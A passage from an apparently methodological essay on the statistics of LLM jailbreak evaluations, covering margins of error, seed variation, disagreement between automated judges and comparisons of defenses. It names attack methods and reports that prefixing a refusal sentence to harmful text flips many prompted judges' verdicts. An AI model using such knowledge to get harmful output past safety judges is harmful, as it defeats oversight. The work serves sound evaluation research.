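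The formula for related models also applies here, so if verdicts on the same request have a correlation of ρ, the 250 verdicts are equivalent to 250/(1 + 4ρ) independent ones. For an ASR near 50%, the margin of error is 6.2 points if ρ is 0, 9.2 points if it is 0.3, and 13.9 points if it is 1. Researchers can account for this correlation without estimating ρ by averaging the five verdicts on each request and calculating the interval from the 50 averages.

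*Systematic Evaluation* tested seven models with 250 prompts each, 50 from each of five attack families. It calculated its intervals as if all 250 verdicts were independent. For Mistral-7B, with an ASR of 62.0%, this gives a margin of about 6.1 points. The paper doesn't say whether the same 50 requests recur in every family. If they do, the true margin could be wider.

The published rates limit how much wider the margin of error could be. Mistral's ASR was 46% for direct requests, 62% for roleplay, 94% for hypothetical framing, 36% for attempts to override its instructions and 72% for disguised text. Because these rates differ, successes can't coincide perfectly across families. The largest possible overlap would give Mistral a margin of 9.7 points. For Llama-3-8B, where disguised text accounts for about three-quarters of the successes, it would give 4.6 points, no wider than under the study's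 method. Repeated requests are therefore at worst a modest problem for this study.

The choice of attack families matters much more. The 6.1-point margin applies to new prompts from the same five families, in equal shares. Reading 62% as Mistral's vulnerability to jailbreaks in general means treating the five families as a sample of all jailbreaks. The spread of the five rates then gives a margin of 28 points, or an interval of 34% to 90%.

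The study also compared the models in pairs, and 14 of the 21 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, with no correction for the number of tests. If all the models were equally vulnerable, about one pair would differ significantly by chance, so most of the 14 differences are probably real. However, the tests ignored that every model received the same prompts. Llama-3.2-3B failed on 77 prompts and Gemma2-9B on 65. The rates for each family imply that only one of the two models failed on between 24 and 88 prompts. If the number was 24, Llama alone failed on 18 and Gemma alone on 6, and a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if the models were equally vulnerable. If it was 88, the split was 50 to 38, which could easily occur by chance. A test that ignores the pairing gives the same weak evidence of a difference in both cases.

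### Fixed models and sampled models

The error bar on an average over models, like that on an average over attack families, depends on whether the claim covers only the ones tested or others like them. For example, under PAIR, AnchorRep lowered ASR by 50, 10, 14, 2 and 10 points on the five models that Wertheizer and colleagues tested, a mean of 17.2 points.

If the five models are fixed, the only uncertainty comes from testing each on 100 requests. Treating the results with and without the defense as independent, the standard error is

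$$\frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{5}\frac{b_m(1-b_m)+d_m(1-d_m)}{100}} = 2.8 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% interval is 17.2 ± 5.5.

If the five models are a sample, the uncertainty in the mean reduction comes from how much the reductions differ between models. Their standard deviation is 18.8 points, so the standard error of the mean is 18.8/√5, or 8.4. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 17.2 ± 23.4 points. The same standard deviation can be used to predict the reduction for one additional model.

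| What the interval is about | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| Mean reduction on these five models, with new requests | 11.7 to 22.7 |
| Mean reduction over all models like these | −6 to 41 |
| Reduction on one more model like these | −40 to 75 |

The top row supports the claim that AnchorRep helped these models on average. The middle row shows that five models are too few to establish the average effect on other models. The bottom row applies to a company whose model wasn't tested, but is almost useless to that company.

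With 10,000 requests per model, the margin for the fixed models would shrink to about half a point, but the margin for sampled models would only fall from 23 points to about 22, because nearly all of the variation comes from real differences between the models. With 20 models and the same spread, the margin for sampled models would be about 9 points.

The interval from −6 to 41 assumes that the models are a random sample, which they aren't, and that reductions follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which is doubtful given one value of 50 and four below 15. Leaving out Llama-3, the model that AnchorRep helped most, narrows the interval to between 1 and 17. Removing the best result makes the evidence for a positive average effect look stronger because it also removes most of the spread. Five models are too few to determine reliably whether Llama-3 is a rare exception or one of many models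 that respond this well.

ASR fell on all five models, so the negative lower limit is not evidence that AnchorRep makes some models less safe. But that consistency is weaker evidence than it seems. If a defense were equally likely to help or harm each model, all five results would point in the same direction one time in 16 (6.25%), which misses the usual 5% standard. A test that counts only directions needs at least six models to meet that standard.

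The narrower interval also depends on assumptions. If AnchorRep only turned successful attacks into failures, comparing results request by request would reduce the margin from 5.5 points to about 3. If some requests make the defense look good on all five models, the margin would grow. The number of requests is also slightly uncertain, because the paper states 100 per attack, but all 50 of its published rates for these attacks are even numbers, which is what 50 requests would produce. With 50 requests, the margin would be 7.7 points.

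### Training the same model again

None of these intervals accounts for random variation in training a defense. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this variation for ordinary fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless sets of instructions, repeating each training run with five seeds and saving the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested the saved models on 440 unsafe requests.

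In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data with the same settings complied with anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Every model received the same requests, so the choice of requests can't explain the difference. If five runs typically span nine points, their standard deviation is about 4 points, and the difference between two models trained once each has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. A paper could then report that one training method beats another by 5 points when both are equally good.

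Other comparisons were more stable. The main finding, that fine-tuning on the harmless data made the models substantially less safe, held for every combination of model and data. The seed mattered more for smaller effects. A higher temperature raised the average compliance of the Llama models, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that someone who had trained a single model might have concluded the opposite. Fraser and colleagues also ran the test five times on one unchanged model and found enough variation to affect how a researcher might interpret the result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning can also change with the benchmark and the judge. Adding seeds while keeping the same benchmark and judge would not reveal this.

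Defenses that change a model's weights involve the same kind of training. Wertheizer and colleagues trained each of their five defended models once for the main results, using seed 42. To check how much the training data mattered, they retrained each model on three other random sets of 30 harmful prompts. Against transferred attacks, the highest ASR in any of the 20 runs was 5%, and each model's worst rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points across its runs. This is good evidence that the defense against transferred attacks doesn't depend on a lucky choice of training data. They did not repeat the adaptive attacks, including PAIR, on the retrained models.

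Their appendix also shows that other properties can be less stable than ASR. Two versions of the defended Llama-3, trained with nominally the same settings and the same seed, both kept ASR low, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts were 7.7 and 27.5 points lower than the undefended model's.

### Ten verdicts in a row

Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm studied the randomness of attacks and judges. They ran PAIR, TAP, Best-of-N (which tries many random variations of a request) and Crescendo (which works up to the request over several turns) against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using five seeds for each attack. Two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard served as judges.

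Their main result uses the strict standard from the previous section, which requires ten harmful verdicts for a success. Compared with requiring a single verdict, this lowered ASR by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's ASR fell from 96% to 80%. PAIR still ranked ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts can only lower ASR, whichever way the judge errs, because a truly harmful response no longer counts if the judge misses it even once. So the drop from 96% to 80% shows that the judges were inconsistent, but it doesn't establish the paper's interpretation that the original success rates were inflated. Only a comparison with human labels could show which figure is closer to the truth.

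The ten verdicts also appear to measure the judge's consistency more than the jailbreak's. When the judge's temperature was zero, ten verdicts gave exactly the same ASR as one. If the target model had written a new response for each verdict, some of the verdicts would probably have changed. The paper's introduction criticizes jailbreak prompts that work on only half of attempts, but this result doesn't measure how often a prompt works.

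The paper contradicts itself about the effect of the judge's temperature. Its list of contributions states that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 "inflates single-shot ASR by up to 54 percentage points," but its results section reports that the same change lowered ASR by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop was for Crescendo, from 86% to 32%, when an attack needed ten harmful verdicts rather than one to count as a success. The results section is more credible because it gives the actual rates, and because a less consistent judge is less likely to return ten harmful verdicts in a row.

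The results for seeds are harder to use because they come from only ten requests, so one changed verdict moves a seed's rate by 10 points. The gap between an attack's best and worst seed was at most 20 points in most combinations, but it reached 50 points for Best-of-N with the larger judge. If every request had an independent 80% chance of success in each run, the best and worst of five runs would typically differ by nearly 30 points. The observed gaps are therefore weak evidence of how much the seed would matter in a test of ordinary size.

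An appendix reports 1,000 requests and 5,000 pairs of request and seed, but rates such as 96%, 86% and 32% are consistent with 50 pairs, or ten requests with five seeds each. The intervals also treat the pairs as independent, although each request appears five times. For PAIR's 80%, the interval would be 67% to 89% with 50 independent pairs, but 49% to 94% if each request gave the same result with all five seeds.

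Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that researchers need not report the seed when they only want to rank attacks, and they advise averaging over at least three seeds for absolute rates. Ten requests are weak evidence for the advice on rankings, which may fail when two attacks have similar success rates. Averaging over three seeds can make a rate more stable, but three runs give a poor estimate of the variation between seeds. The true standard deviation could plausibly be half to six times the measured one with three runs, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a general guide for engineering and computer science, recommends at least ten seeds for each configuration and at least 30 if the effect is small.

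### What papers report

Most jailbreak papers appear to fall well short of that. Beyer and colleagues write that researchers rarely include uncertainty in safety evaluations, and Fraser and colleagues write that researchers usually run fine-tuning experiments only once because of their cost. These are the impressions of people who know the field, and a systematic count would be better evidence.

Some papers explain the omission in their checklists for conference reviewers. *VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a jailbreak attack, answers "No" to the question about error bars, explaining that running several seeds would be too expensive and that many well-known jailbreaking papers don't include error bars either. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), on benchmarks for AI agents, also gives the cost of using commercial models as its reason for not running more seeds. Wertheizer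 and colleagues describe single runs with a fixed seed as standard for large evaluations.

Repeating whole experiments is difficult because they can take so much compute. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG with its default settings passes text through the target model 256,000 times for each request. But a confidence interval for the sampling of requests can be computed from the number of successes and the number of requests, without new runs. For VERA, this interval would also include some of the attack's own randomness, because the method trains a separate attacker for every request.

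Such intervals would help readers of VERA's main results, which come from 400 requests per model. On Orca 2, VERA succeeded 72.0% of the time and its closest rival, AutoDAN, 71.0%. If we treat the two results as independent, the margin of error on that one-point lead is about 6 points, so the test doesn't show which attack is better. On Gemini Pro, VERA led TAP by 48.5% to 38.8%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so that lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the requests. Lochab and colleagues mark VERA as the best attack in both columns of their table.

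## When judges disagree about what counts as success

Repeating a test with new seeds and more requests reduces random error, but it doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time. *JailMeter* ran eight published judging methods on 330 responses that contained no obvious refusals. People had labeled 22% of them as successful jailbreaks. The ASR for these responses, calculated from the published precision and recall, ranges from 0% to 92% depending on the method.

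### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot." *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 such phrases as its main judge and counts almost any response without one as a success. Scoring about 215,000 responses this way cost nothing. But phrase matching counts a response that apologizes and then complies as a refusal, and it counts gibberish and refusals in unlisted words as successes.

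A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labeled examples to give one kind of verdict. The HarmBench classifier and Meta's Llama Guard are two such models. Classifiers can misjudge responses unlike those they learned from, and *JailMeter* notes that Llama Guard covers only the risk categories in its safety policy.

Researchers can also have a general chat model grade responses using written instructions. With StrongREJECT, a well-known set of such instructions, the model judges whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The grades depend on the choice of model as well as the wording. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who built the PandaGuard testing framework, gave three models identical instructions and found GPT-4o the strictest.

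Researchers check the other kinds of judge against human labels, but people make mistakes too. Timm and colleagues took 84 responses on which their automated judge and a human labeler disagreed, and had reviewers relabel them without seeing either verdict. The reviewers agreed with the automated judge on 18. Nobody relabeled the responses on which the judge and the labeler had agreed, so the review could raise the judge's measured accuracy but not lower it.

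### Different definitions of success

Two judges can disagree because they use different definitions of success, or because one misapplies a definition they share. More accurate judges would fix only the second problem.

Judges may disagree about whether an attack succeeded if the response gives half the steps of a harmful procedure and adds warnings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, counts partial compliance as harmful, even if the information is wrong. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also counts partial success as success. *JailMeter* requires a complete answer, and Shen and colleagues require a rating of 10 out of 10, so both would probably count this response as a failure.

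Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight attacks with phrase matching, a trained classifier and a language model that followed StrongREJECT's criteria. The table shows the scores for two of the attacks, averaged over the three target models, and then the scores for each model, averaged over all eight attacks.

| | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation attack | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
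| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Vicuna, all attacks | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3, all attacks | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama 2, all attacks | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |

The translation attack, which puts the request into a less common language, ranks first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses weren't refusals, so phrase matching was correct by its own definition to count them as successes. The classifier's result is harder to defend, because it flagged 40 of the 50 responses, at least 21 of which were only translations. The classifier also gave DeepInception a much lower rate than the written criteria did, so it isn't simply more lenient.

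In this study, the three models keep the same order under every judge, with Vicuna the most vulnerable and Llama 2 the least, but which attack is strongest depends on the judge. The gap between models also depends on the judge. Vicuna's ASR is 42 points above Llama 2's under phrase matching and 13 points above it under the classifier.

Shen and colleagues measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between phrase matching and the language-model judges, kappa was only 0.071 to 0.126. A difference in strictness alone could produce values this low. Suppose phrase matching counts half of all responses as successes and a language model counts 5%, all of which phrase matching also counted. Kappa would then be 0.10. Phrase matching gave consistently higher success rates in this study, so its broader definition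 may explain much of the low agreement.

### How judge errors change a success rate

Once researchers have settled on a definition, two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If *a* is the true success rate, then

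$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\times a + \text{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a comparison can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both models. In their example, two models have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. On the first model, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the expected ASR is 46%. On the second, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the expected ASR is 60%, and the second model looks 14 points less safe than the first.

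Real judges can have much larger errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, each labeled by three people. By majority vote, 45.3% of the responses were harmful. Recall was 0.974 for the HarmBench classifier but only 0.06 to 0.65 for the three prompted language models. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published results.

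| Judge | TPR | FPR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.160 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 0.126 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 0.009 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 0.006 | 3.0% |

These results don't show that prompted language models are bad judges in general. The three models are small, and Gao did not tune the grading instructions, so their wording may have caused some of the low recall.

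If a judge makes the same errors with and without a defense, the formula gives the effect on the measured reduction:

$$\text{ASR}_b-\text{ASR}_d = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(a_b-a_d)$$

Here *b* and *d* are the results without and with the defense. Suppose a defense lowers the true rate from 45% to 5%. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates, the measured ASR would fall from 53% to 20%, a reduction of 33 points instead of 40. The relative reduction would be 62% instead of 89%. Constant errors therefore make a good defense look weaker than it is. As long as the TPR is higher than the FPR, they can't make a useless defense look effective or put two defenses in the wrong order, apart from chance.

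### Errors that differ between models

The assumption of constant errors can fail badly. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with jailbreaks spread over several messages. DeepSeek-R1-7B was the most vulnerable when Llama Guard was the judge, with an ASR of 83.3% on a single attempt, but the least vulnerable when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, at 26.6%. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest ASR under GPT-4o-mini (80.4%) and the third highest under Llama Guard.

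Song and colleagues also compared the judges with people on a sample of responses. They published the agreement, kappa and false positive rate for each target model. Working backward from these figures, which fit 149 labeled responses per model, gives the share that each judge counted as harmful:

| Target model | People | Llama Guard | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 80% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93% | 72% | 87% |
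| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 90% | 79% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 66% | 19% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 70% | 58% | 66% |

The GPT judge detected 92% of the successful attacks on GPT-4.1-mini but 4% of those on DeepSeek-R1-7B. A reader relying only on this judge would rank the DeepSeek model safest of the five, although people found nine in ten of that model's sampled responses harmful. The paper identifies the judge inconsistently, as GPT-4o-mini in the main test and GPT-4.1-mini in the comparison with people.

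Llama Guard's false positive rate ranged from 0% on GPT-4.1-mini to 60% on DeepSeek-R1-7B. The 60% rate is based on only 15 harmless responses, 9 of which Llama Guard flagged as harmful. It also missed 25 harmful responses from the same model, so overall it understated the attack success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar reversal in an earlier jailbreak study. Claude Haiku had an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% under a rule-based judge, but under a ChatGPT judge Haiku had 64% and Sonnet 36%.

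A defense can also change how often the judge errs. Gao took harmful responses that each judge had correctly flagged and added one refusal sentence at the start, leaving the harmful text unchanged. The three prompted models reversed 39% to 88% of their verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%. If one of the prompted models is the judge, a defense that only teaches a model to apologize before complying could cut the measured ASR by more than a third. The refusal sentence also misled one of two human annotators in two of the 80 altered responses they checked.

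Unequal errors don't always change a conclusion. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compared four versions of an attack that uses images, and a person relabeled 250 of the responses. Agreement between the person and the automated judge (kappa) ranged from 0.50 to 0.68 across the four versions. Switching to human labels would raise one version's ASR by 7.2 points and lower another's by 3.4, but it would not reverse any of the paper's main rankings. The gap between those two versions would still change by 10.6 points, which might have been enough to erase a smaller difference.

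### Correcting for the errors

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$a=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 for the first model and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 for the second, or 50% for both. The correction works there because it uses separate error rates for each model. A defense paper would need separate error rates with and without the defense, since the defense may change the style of the responses.

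The correction is unstable when the TPR and FPR are close, because it divides any error in the measured ASR by the difference between them. If they are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true rate, and the formula divides by zero.

Judges' error rates are estimates, often from small samples. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) checked two judges, GPT-4 and phrase matching, against three experts on 100 responses. Each judge missed 13.2% of the real successes, but GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8% of the failures as successes, while phrase matching wrongly flagged 53.2%. If each judge reported an attack success rate of 60% in a new test, correcting for these errors would give 67% for GPT-4 and 20% for phrase matching.

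The 100 labels are enough to correct the GPT-4 judge's rate fairly well, but they leave the corrected rate for phrase matching nearly useless. The FPRs fit 3 false positives among 62 failures for GPT-4 and 33 for phrase matching, so their 95% Wilson intervals are 2% to 13% and 41% to 65%. Over those intervals, GPT-4's corrected rate stays between 64% and 68%, while the one for phrase matching runs from 41% down to impossible values below zero.

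Gao recommends a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. As Gao notes, this removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed. On Gao's data, it works well for the HarmBench classifier, turning 52.9% into 44.1%, close to the true 45.3%. It works poorly for Qwen2.5-7B, turning 8.4% into 7.9%, because that judge's main problem is missed successes.

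Precision also depends on the true rate, so researchers can't safely measure it once and reuse it. In the example where a defense lowers the true rate from 45% to 5%, the HarmBench classifier's precision would fall from about 0.83 to 0.24, because most of the remaining flagged responses would be false alarms. Multiplying the defended model's 20% flagged rate by the old precision would give about 17%, more than three times the true rate.

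*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) applied the precision correction to twelve models, and their mean vulnerability fell from 46–51% to 27–30%. For one set of jailbreaks, the judge's precision was 0.602 in this audit and 0.484 in a second audit of 150 other models. The researchers had planned to correct models trained on different data separately if a test showed that the judge's precision differed between them. The test found no such difference, but they note that this isn't evidence that the judge errs equally on all of them.

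### False successes over many attempts

Even a low false positive rate can greatly inflate a best-of-*K* result, because false successes add up over many attempts just as real ones do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, a defense that never let a harmful response through would still have a measured best-of-100 ASR of about 63%. With 10,000 attempts, a false positive rate of 0.01% would have the same effect.

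The correction for judge error also becomes less stable with more attempts. A best-of-100 ASR has to be corrected using the per-request FPR of 63%, even though the judge misclassifies only 1% of individual harmless responses. Even if the judge caught every real success, TPR would exceed FPR by only 0.37.

False successes add up more slowly if the judge's errors are concentrated on a few requests, just as real successes do when only a few requests are vulnerable. Researchers therefore need to check the judge on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best response, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

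*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows how much a small difference in strictness can matter. It scored the same 12 million responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with two judges. Granite flagged 4.4% of them as unsafe, and the stricter HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. But each of the 400 prompts had 30,000 responses, so even the HarmBench classifier flagged at least one response for all but 2 prompts. When a success required both judges to flag the same response, 23 prompts had none. The paper does not establish how many of the other 377 prompts had a real success.

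### The Coin Flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* makes the strongest claim against automated judges, that they perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip." The audit covers 100 HarmBench requests, four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five prompting methods: plain requests, GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and a GCG variant that uses a judge's feedback to improve its prompts. People rated responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers checked 90 ratings and agreed with the labelers' verdict 95% of the time.

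The audit then compared four automated judges with the human labels. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. A different threshold would not have solved the problem. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful Llama response above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

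The paper gives its number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first is right, because the researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labelers for the other 4,272. The paper also swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless responses. The 1,437 harmful responses were 22% of the total, not 78%, and the 5,205 harmless ones were 78%. The sample for the accuracy tests confirms that harmful responses were the minority, because it had 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, which is close to the largest balanced sample that 1,437 harmful responses allow.

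The coin-flip claim covers only responses that one judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because those were the only ones people labeled. This left out clear refusals, which are easy to judge, and meant that every harmless response in the sample was one that this judge had misclassified. Suppose a test produces 900 clear refusals and 100 flagged responses, and a second judge is right about 99% of the refusals and 55% of the rest. The second judge's overall accuracy is then about 95%, so the audit's results are compatible with the high agreement that earlier studies reported.

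The balanced sample also has a different mix of responses from the one a judge would be given in use, which can make the judge's positive verdicts look more reliable than they are. For example, a judge that flags 80% of harmful responses and 70% of harmless ones is 55% accurate on a balanced sample, where 53% of the responses it flags are harmful. In the audit's original mix, only 24% of the responses it flags would be harmful.

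The audit still casts doubt on published success rates, because they count flagged responses as successes, and nearly four in five of the flagged responses were false alarms according to the human labels. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N went from the highest ASR of the five methods to the lowest when the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision.

This reversal shows that Best-of-N produces many false alarms, but not that it is the weakest attack. The correction multiplies by precision, the estimated chance that a single flagged response is real, but Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts at one request and collect many flagged responses. If precision is 20% and the responses are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten flagged responses is real. The paper makes a related point when it recommends collecting several flagged responses per request.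 The corrected rates also leave out any successes that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labeled the responses it had rated safe.

### Panels of judges

Combining several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three are wrong about the same 20% of responses, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding more judges that make the same mistakes doesn't help.

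In the Coin Flip audit, the judges often made the same errors. One judge was right about 54% of all responses but only 17% of those that the other three had all misjudged. By the same comparison, accuracy fell from 59% to 30% for a second judge and from 51% to 23% for a third. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would not have fallen. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

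A stricter voting rule can reduce false positives. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses the four-of-five rule mentioned earlier, with each judge model from a different vendor. If each judge independently flagged 10% of harmless responses by mistake, the panel would wrongly flag about 0.05% of them. If the judges all made the same errors, it would still wrongly flag 10%. The judges also need to be similarly strict. One judge on the study's previous three-member panel confirmed 99% to 100% of the responses it received, so in practice a single vote decided the outcome.

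That panel reviews only responses that a faster scorer has already flagged, so it can remove false successes but can't recover missed ones. Averaging the judges' scores wouldn't recover them either when all the judges err in the same direction. In Song and colleagues' labeled sample, Llama Guard and the GPT judge both gave a lower ASR than people did on all five models. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, the two judges' average ASR is 41%, and no weighted average could exceed 79%, while people found 90% of the responses harmful.

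## What a comparable defense claim requires

A judge that misses most successes on one model distorts comparisons between models, but it does much less damage when researchers compare two defenses on that same model. The same is true of most problems with success rates. Two defenses are comparable, as the term is used here, if researchers tested both:

- on the same target models, with the same settings
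- with the same requests
- with equal attack effort
- with the same attempt budget
- with the same judge, checked on responses from both defenses
- at a similar cost in usefulness

For equal effort, an adaptive attack has to search for new prompts against each defense with the same amount of computing, rather than reuse identical prompts. Beyer and colleagues advise fixing either the attacker's budget or the success rate when comparing attacks. Researchers can compare defenses the same way, by the ASR at a given budget or the budget needed to reach a given ASR.

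Conditions that look minor, such as prompt length, can decide how two defenses compare. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested small add-ons that push a model toward the principles in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Against four fixed jailbreaks in short prompts, a safety instruction in the system message did about as well as the add-ons. They then inserted filler, up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments) of a 1908 book about horses, between the instruction and one type of jailbreak. With enough filler, the instructed model did worse than the same model with filler and no instruction, while the add-ons still worked.

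### A low success rate from a broken model

A model that answers every request with gibberish has an ASR of 0%, so ASR alone can't show that a defense is any good. Wertheizer and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared AnchorRep with four earlier defenses. They sent each defended model 1,320 harmless requests that sound harmful and counted how many answers were garbled. The table shows part of their results for Llama-3.

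| Defense | ASR, attacks developed on Llama-3 | ASR, transferred attacks | Harmless requests refused | Answers garbled | Knowledge test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% to 2% | 66.0% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 0% | 17.4% | 77.1% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 4% | 1.0% | 66.0% | 0.1% | 66.9% |
| AnchorRep | 1% | 1.1% | 58.3% | 0% | 66.3% |

Circuit Breakers has the lowest ASR, 0%, but it garbled 77.1% of the answers to harmless requests. The judging process counts a garbled response as a failed attack. If the answers to harmful requests were also garbled, which seems likely, the 0% is partly due to the model's inability to write coherently. Attacks on the undefended model also succeeded at most 5% of the time, so the defense could have lowered ASR by no more than 5 percentage points.

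The usual checks would have missed the gibberish. Refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.6 points, which looks like a large improvement only because gibberish doesn't count as a refusal. The score on the multiple-choice knowledge test fell by just 1.6 points. But if no answer was both garbled and a refusal, only 5.5% of the harmless requests got a usable answer, compared with 34% without a defense.

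Circuit Breakers might do better with other settings, because Wertheizer and colleagues retrained it using its published recipe but tuned AnchorRep for each model. On Mistral, Circuit Breakers cut the success rate of transferred attacks from about a third to 1% but garbled 22.1% of answers.

They also required a good defense to have a transfer ASR of at most 2%, give no garbled answers, and raise the refusal rate on harmless requests by at most 8 percentage points. Only AnchorRep consistently met these criteria. But RMU on Llama-3 missed them because of a single garbled answer out of 1,320, and Llama-3 with no defense would have met them. Both would exceed the 2% limit if it also covered attacks developed on Llama-3. Researchers should set such limits before testing and check whether the undefended model already meets them.

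The judging also differed somewhat. The undefended rates are based on unreviewed verdicts from an automated process. For the defended models, people checked the apparent successes and overturned those with no usable harmful content, which can only lower the defended rates.

### Matching the cost in usefulness

Defenses with adjustable strength are easier to match. Researchers can set each one to refuse the same share of harmless requests, then compare ASRs. They can also plot ASR against refusals at several strengths, as Lowet and Kurzeja did. One version of their add-on changes the model's weights and another changes its internal activations. Against jailbreaks spread over several messages, the weight version had a better trade-off than a simpler steering method at every strength tested. The activation version protected better only at full strength or above, where it also refused more harmless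 requests.

At full strength, both versions raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points and lowered scores on tests of coding and tool use. Comparing them with a milder defense on ASR alone would unfairly favor them.

Speed is part of usefulness too. The largest version of the safety classifier in *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes 57 milliseconds per input. An earlier classifier of the same size, which writes out its reasoning first, takes 792 milliseconds. If the two stopped the same attacks, most companies would prefer the faster one.

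Beyer and colleagues want every defense paper to report how often the model refuses harmless requests, alongside its attack success rate. Even a group with little money can measure these refusals, because each request needs only one response and no attack.

### From the grid to a claim

With matched tests, the analysis can follow a fixed order:

1. **Fix the main measure in advance.** Researchers write down the models, requests, attacks, attempt budget, judge, scale and weights before they see any results.
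2. **Publish every cell of the grid.** Each response gets a row with its model, defense, request, attack, attempt number, seed and verdict. Two defenses and an undefended condition, tested on six models with 200 requests and ten attempts, produce 36,000 rows. Researchers can publish the verdicts even if they withhold the harmful text.
3. **Compare the defenses within each model and request.** This removes differences in difficulty that have nothing to do with the defenses.
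4. **Report the effect on each model.** Readers also need the spread of these effects and the highest ASR that remains on any model.
5. **Give an average last.** It should name its scale and weights, such as "percentage points, all models equal."

Worst-case results, for the weakest model and the best attack, belong beside the average, and a company that has to meet a limit should rely on them. But they don't replace the average, because a maximum depends on a single cell of the grid. Two defenses may both leave the weakest of six models with a 90% attack success rate while one of them protects the other five far better, which matters to a company that runs one of those five.

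### Pairing the results

Suppose 30 of 100 requests get past defense A and 20 get past defense B. If researchers treat these as two separate samples, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of 11.9 points and could easily be due to chance.

The grid contains more information than that. Suppose 15 requests got past both defenses, 15 got past only A, and 5 got past only B. With *u* requests that beat only A and *v* that beat only B, the difference and its standard error are

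$$\frac{u-v}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{u+v-\frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

The margin of error is now 8.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 18.5 points and excludes zero. Readers can't calculate this interval from the two ASRs alone.

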